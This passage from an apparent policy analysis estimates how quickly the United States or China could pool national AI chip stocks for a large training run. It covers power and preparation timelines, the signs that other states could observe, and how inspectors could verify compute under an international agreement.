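Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning would make better use of those sites, and China could then use most of the 1.15 million chips instead of 460,000. However, H100-equivalents understate the American advantage in this kind of work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's research, states that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for half of the arithmetic but 73 percent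 of the capacity for agents. These figures are modeled, and in one test Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.

### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the US government could mount a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it consolidated private compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at their peaks. That is about 20 times the central estimate for a US run on existing chips.

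Most of the difference comes from new purchases. Epoch AI started with about $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States and added about $230 billion a year, in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales. That gave 27 million H100-equivalents, which it assumed could all work on one run. At 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, they would deliver 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which matches the headline figure. Epoch AI also gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the same chips, but that would require utilization above 60 percent.

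The forecast of 27 million chips now looks too low. The United States probably has about that many running already, a year earlier than forecast and without a national project. *AI data centers* also reports that AI infrastructure investment reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 0.8 percent that Epoch AI based on the Apollo program.

But more government money would not necessarily produce more chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production has become a binding constraint and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A national project that bought chips in 2026 would mostly take them from companies that had planned to use them.

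A more serious problem is that Epoch AI's power estimate seems too low. Epoch AI calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. Six months later, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that these chips needed over 10 gigawatts. That is at least 670 watts each if the total was close to 15 million. The 10-gigawatt figure may cover only the chips, since Epoch AI calculates power that way in its data on owners. Epoch AI says a whole data center draws about twice as much.

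The 7.4-gigawatt figure is low, probably because Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by their utilization. A note to its 2025 estimate lists 40 percent utilization among the power assumptions. Multiplying by it would be a mistake, because a chip that performs 40 percent of its peak arithmetic still draws much more than 40 percent of its peak power. Removing that factor raises the figure to 18.5 gigawatts, or 685 watts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts for computing equipment, or 845 watts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts before cooling.

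This changes Epoch AI's conclusion about location. It thought the government could power a single site with the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, but that is less than half of the 18.5 gigawatts that a run on 27 million chips would need. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts when it is complete in 2028. The run would therefore need at least eight sites of that size and would incur the losses from joining them.

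Epoch AI also estimated that consolidating existing chips would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. Later data support this for the number of chips. OpenAI, the largest user at the end of 2025, had 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The American stock then in operation was 5 to 7 times as large, depending on installation delays, and the five leading developers together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI.

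A project that controls 4 to 5 times as many chips as OpenAI cannot mount a training run 4 to 5 times as large. Suppose 11.5 million H100-equivalents were running in the United States at the end of 2025. Under the high estimates for the share of chips the government obtains, the share of those at usable sites, and training efficiency, the project would have the equivalent of 4.9 million in one cluster, or 2.8 times OpenAI's total. Under the central estimates, it would have about 1.2 million, which is less than OpenAI's total but about a third more than the half OpenAI used for research and training. The gain would be as large as Epoch AI suggests only if the government took nearly all the chips and lost very little computing power in joining the sites.

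### The calendar before the run

These estimates cover 100 days of training but not the preparation. The times below for clearing existing work off the chips, renting network circuits and testing are rough judgments, because no government has tried to pool chips this way.

| Step | Time | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Survey chips and choose sites | 1 to 3 weeks | Nothing |
| Issue legal orders | Days in China after a decision to mobilize, up to 3 weeks in the United States | Choice of sites |
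| Clear current work | 2 to 4 weeks | Legal orders |
| Connect the sites | About a month for rented circuits, 2 to 4 months for dark fiber | Choice of sites |
| Adapt the software | Weeks if code exists, several months for an unfamiliar chip | Choice of chips |
| Test the whole system | About a month | Links, software and some of the chips |

Clearing the chips, connecting them and adapting the software can overlap. Engineers can adapt the software on a few thousand chips while customers are still leaving the rest, and carriers can prepare circuits before owners hand over their machines. The total time therefore depends on the slowest of these three steps, plus the time for the survey and the tests.

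For sites that need dark fiber, the links will usually be the slowest step, so preparation would take about four to five months. With rented circuits and familiar Nvidia chips, it could take two to three months, much of it spent on legal orders and clearing, especially if an owner went to court. If China relied on Huawei chips for pretraining, software would probably be the slowest step, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that it might fail altogether.

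A government would be tempted to cut the tests short. Epoch AI warns that large increases in scale need experiments and smaller trial runs, which take time however much money is available, and suggests that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. The American run in the central estimate would be about 22 times as large as Grok 3's, with engineers from several companies working together for the first time. A fault that might cause a week's delay if found during testing could waste most of the run if found on day 60.

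Newly ordered equipment would rarely arrive in time to help. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and building a new data center takes one to two years, although xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. But chips that companies had already ordered would keep arriving. At recent growth rates, the American stock would grow by about a quarter for every three months of preparation, so delay would hurt the United States less than China.

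### What other states could notice

The earliest sign might be a legal act, such as a formal Chinese mobilization. But American priority orders and informal requests to Chinese firms could stay private until customers started losing their machines.

The central American pool would take more than 5 million H100-equivalents from their current users. If the chips came from cloud customers, thousands of companies would notice within days and many would complain publicly. If they came from the research departments of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies' chatbots would still be available. Outsiders might then see only a delay in new models and hear rumors from staff, and they would probably need several months to be sure that the chips had been diverted.

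Work on the links would show up at about the same time if crews had to dig trenches for new cables, but leasing dark fiber or renting circuits would be much harder to spot.

Power use would be a weak sign of a pooled training run because the chips already draw electricity. Epoch AI finds large data centers through satellite and thermal images, permits and company statements, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment on the roof. About 80 percent of the time, its estimates come within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a training run raised a site's draw from 70 to 95 percent of capacity, the increase would be about as large as that margin of error. The cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use, so a foreign government would need power company records or repeated thermal images to track actual use.

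Chinese pools would use more power for the same computing. Horinger has 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.5 times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2. At that ratio, the central Chinese pool would need about a gigawatt. But the power would be spread over several sites that were already operating, so other states would see little new construction.

Network traffic might reveal that sites were working together. To detect a customer secretly splitting a job among cloud companies, Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which addresses, but they expect this to be difficult unless the companies share information. A developer could also hide the pattern by delaying exchanges for a few training steps. A foreign government watching a state pool would have even less access, because the state could order the cloud companies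 and carriers to keep the traffic records secret.

### What inspectors would count

An agreement could give inspectors direct access, so they wouldn't have to rely on outside signs. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors start by counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to check that none leave. They think governments could begin this immediately. Future chips might report their own location, but only if their makers could prevent tampering.

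A chip count does not show what the chips are used for, so Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which each data center keeps a register of its jobs and inspectors check samples by rerunning them. The data center then has to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Accounting for the chip-hours of a large stock requires very thorough checking. The 27 million chips in the central American estimate provide about 240 billion chip-hours a year, and the central pooled run would use 8.4 billion, or 3.6 percent. If inspectors verified 99 percent of the hours, the remaining 1 percent would be enough for a run of about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, before any losses from pooling. In China, the remaining 1 percent would allow about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors could therefore use accounting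 to rule out a run at the frontier, but they could easily miss a smaller violation.

Bandwidth limits would address pooling more directly. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but outside links too slow for anything except text. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware but not to the owner's code. A group of 128 chips would be far too small to train the running example's model, and it could not exchange gradients with other groups. It could still serve a slightly smaller model to users. It could also generate rollouts, although the slow link would make it hard to keep the model up to date.

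Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs. These could work well against a pool because so many people would have to take part. Ten campuses would need hundreds of technicians, several teams of engineers and the staff of at least one fiber company, and many of them would have worked for rival firms until recently. Employees in China would take a much greater risk by speaking to inspectors, so both would probably be less reliable there.

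### Links built in advance

A state that starts with separate companies and unconnected sites would need two to five months of preparation and more than three months of training. Other states would probably notice something within the first two months, leaving them about four months or more to respond before the run ended.

Much of that warning disappears if the sites are already working together. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several campuses as a growing priority for the industry. Google has groups of neighboring campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, each with about 510,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's site data. Together the two groups have as many chips as the running example, with one owner, one kind of chip and staff who know the software. Microsoft's network between its Fairwater campuses could serve the same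 purpose for Nvidia chips.

At such sites, the government would only have to issue an order, clear the chips and run a short test. That might take three to six weeks, or less if the owner had agreed to the terms beforehand. The whole breakout would take four to five months, most of it training. In Gan's model of a secret violation, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up. A pool prepared in advance could just meet that deadline, but one built from scratch would miss it.

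China is also building links before it needs them. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that one research network connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometers of fiber. This is the network for which official media claimed 98 percent efficiency. If the fiber has enough capacity and reaches the right campuses, Beijing could prepare for a run without any construction that foreigners would notice.

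Companies and research networks have good commercial and scientific reasons to build links between large sites, so other states cannot treat these links as evidence of a planned breakout. To estimate breakout time realistically, inspectors would have to record the capacity of the links as well as the number of chips, and find out which sites had already trained a model together.
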